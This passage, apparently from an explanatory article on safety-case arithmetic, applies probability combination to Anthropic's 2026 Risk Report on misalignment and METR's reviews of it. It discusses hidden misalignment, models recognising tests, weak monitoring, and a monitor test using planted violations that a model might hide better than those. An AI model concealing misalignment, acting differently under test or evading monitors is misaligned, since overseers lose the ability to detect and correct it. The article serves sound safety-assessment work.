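Two simple methods combine the seven probabilities. The *product* method multiplies them, which assumes that they are independent. The *sum of doubts* method adds the probabilities that each component is wrong and subtracts the total from 1. With equal confidence in every component, both methods require about 99.3% for each to reach 95% overall. If one component has only 95%, the other six must be certain.

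Larger arguments are harder still:

| Confidence in each component | 7 components, sum of doubts | 7 components, product | 50 components, sum of doubts | 50 components, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 48% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 65% | 70% | 0% | 8% |
| 99% | 93% | 93% | 50% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 95% | 95% |

A 95/95 test would therefore use up all the doubt allowed in a case that has to reach 95%. Thirty-one more successful runs would raise the test's confidence to 99%, but the other six components would still need 99.3% each, and more runs would not raise those figures. To do this arithmetic, the assessor would also need a posterior confidence, not a classical confidence level.

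Adding up the doubts gives a valid lower limit on overall confidence however the components are related, although Barrett and colleagues write that both methods assume independence. The true confidence may be much higher if the doubts tend to be right or wrong together, as they might when the same team and budget are behind all three parts of the response. With seven components at 95% each, overall confidence could then be anywhere from 65% to 95%.

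More seriously, both methods penalise thoroughness. An engineer who splits one vague claim into five precise ones adds five doubts and lowers the total, even though the argument has probably improved. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to adjust the result upwards to compensate, but this brings back the subjective judgement that the calculation was supposed to constrain. They recommend such totals mainly for less critical systems.

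Separate arguments for the same claim can reduce the doubt about it. If two arguments are independent, either would be enough on its own, and each leaves a 5% doubt, together they leave 0.25%. But separate arguments can share a hidden mistake, just as separately written programs can.

The individual probabilities are also hard to obtain. Barrett and colleagues asked a panel of language models, in place of human experts, to estimate the probability that each of eight doubts about the template was justified. Seven of the estimates were between 62% and 73%, including 67% for the concern that companies have incentives not to shut a model down. Repeating the exercise changed the estimates by only a few percentage points, so the panel was consistent, though not necessarily right. More work on the safety case should remove or reduce most of these doubts, but the starting point is far from 99.3%.

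### A low-risk conclusion about AI models

AI companies now publish long safety arguments that mostly use words instead of numerical probabilities. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment*, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. One of the argument's eight main claims is that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about is "very unlikely". Another is that if such misalignment exists, safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

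The "very unlikely" claim rests on four lines of evidence, none of which is said to support more than "unlikely" by itself. Combining them into a stronger claim is reasonable if they are independent. If each one cut the odds of hidden misalignment by a factor of four, together they would cut the odds by a factor of 256. But if all four had the same blind spot, they might cut the odds by only a factor of four. Anthropic acknowledges one possible blind spot, that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

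Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument on behalf of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk as of July 2026 was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

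That last doubt is about the weight of the evidence. If a company's methods would probably find low risk whether the risk was low or high, a finding of low risk has a weight close to zero.

The review was limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

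An argument from limited capability can be sound. A delivery robot that can't exceed walking pace can't hit anyone at 60 km/h, however bad its software is. But the argument no longer holds once a model gains the capability, and a long record of harmless use of weaker models can't replace it. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had already raised its own rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" since its previous report.

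The report's section on AI that automates research raises the same difficulty. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covered the February 2026 edition, which rated this risk as very low, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the August edition. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

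Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. If a company gave a single probability of catastrophe, the figure would therefore be mostly judgement, however carefully the company calculated it.

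Narrower claims are more promising. For example, a company could plant rule-breaking actions in its agents' records and count how many its monitor catches. If the monitor caught all 299 independently chosen violations, its miss rate for violations of that kind would be below 1% with 95% confidence. An outside evaluator could repeat the test. The bound would not cover a model that hides its violations better than the testers hid the planted ones.
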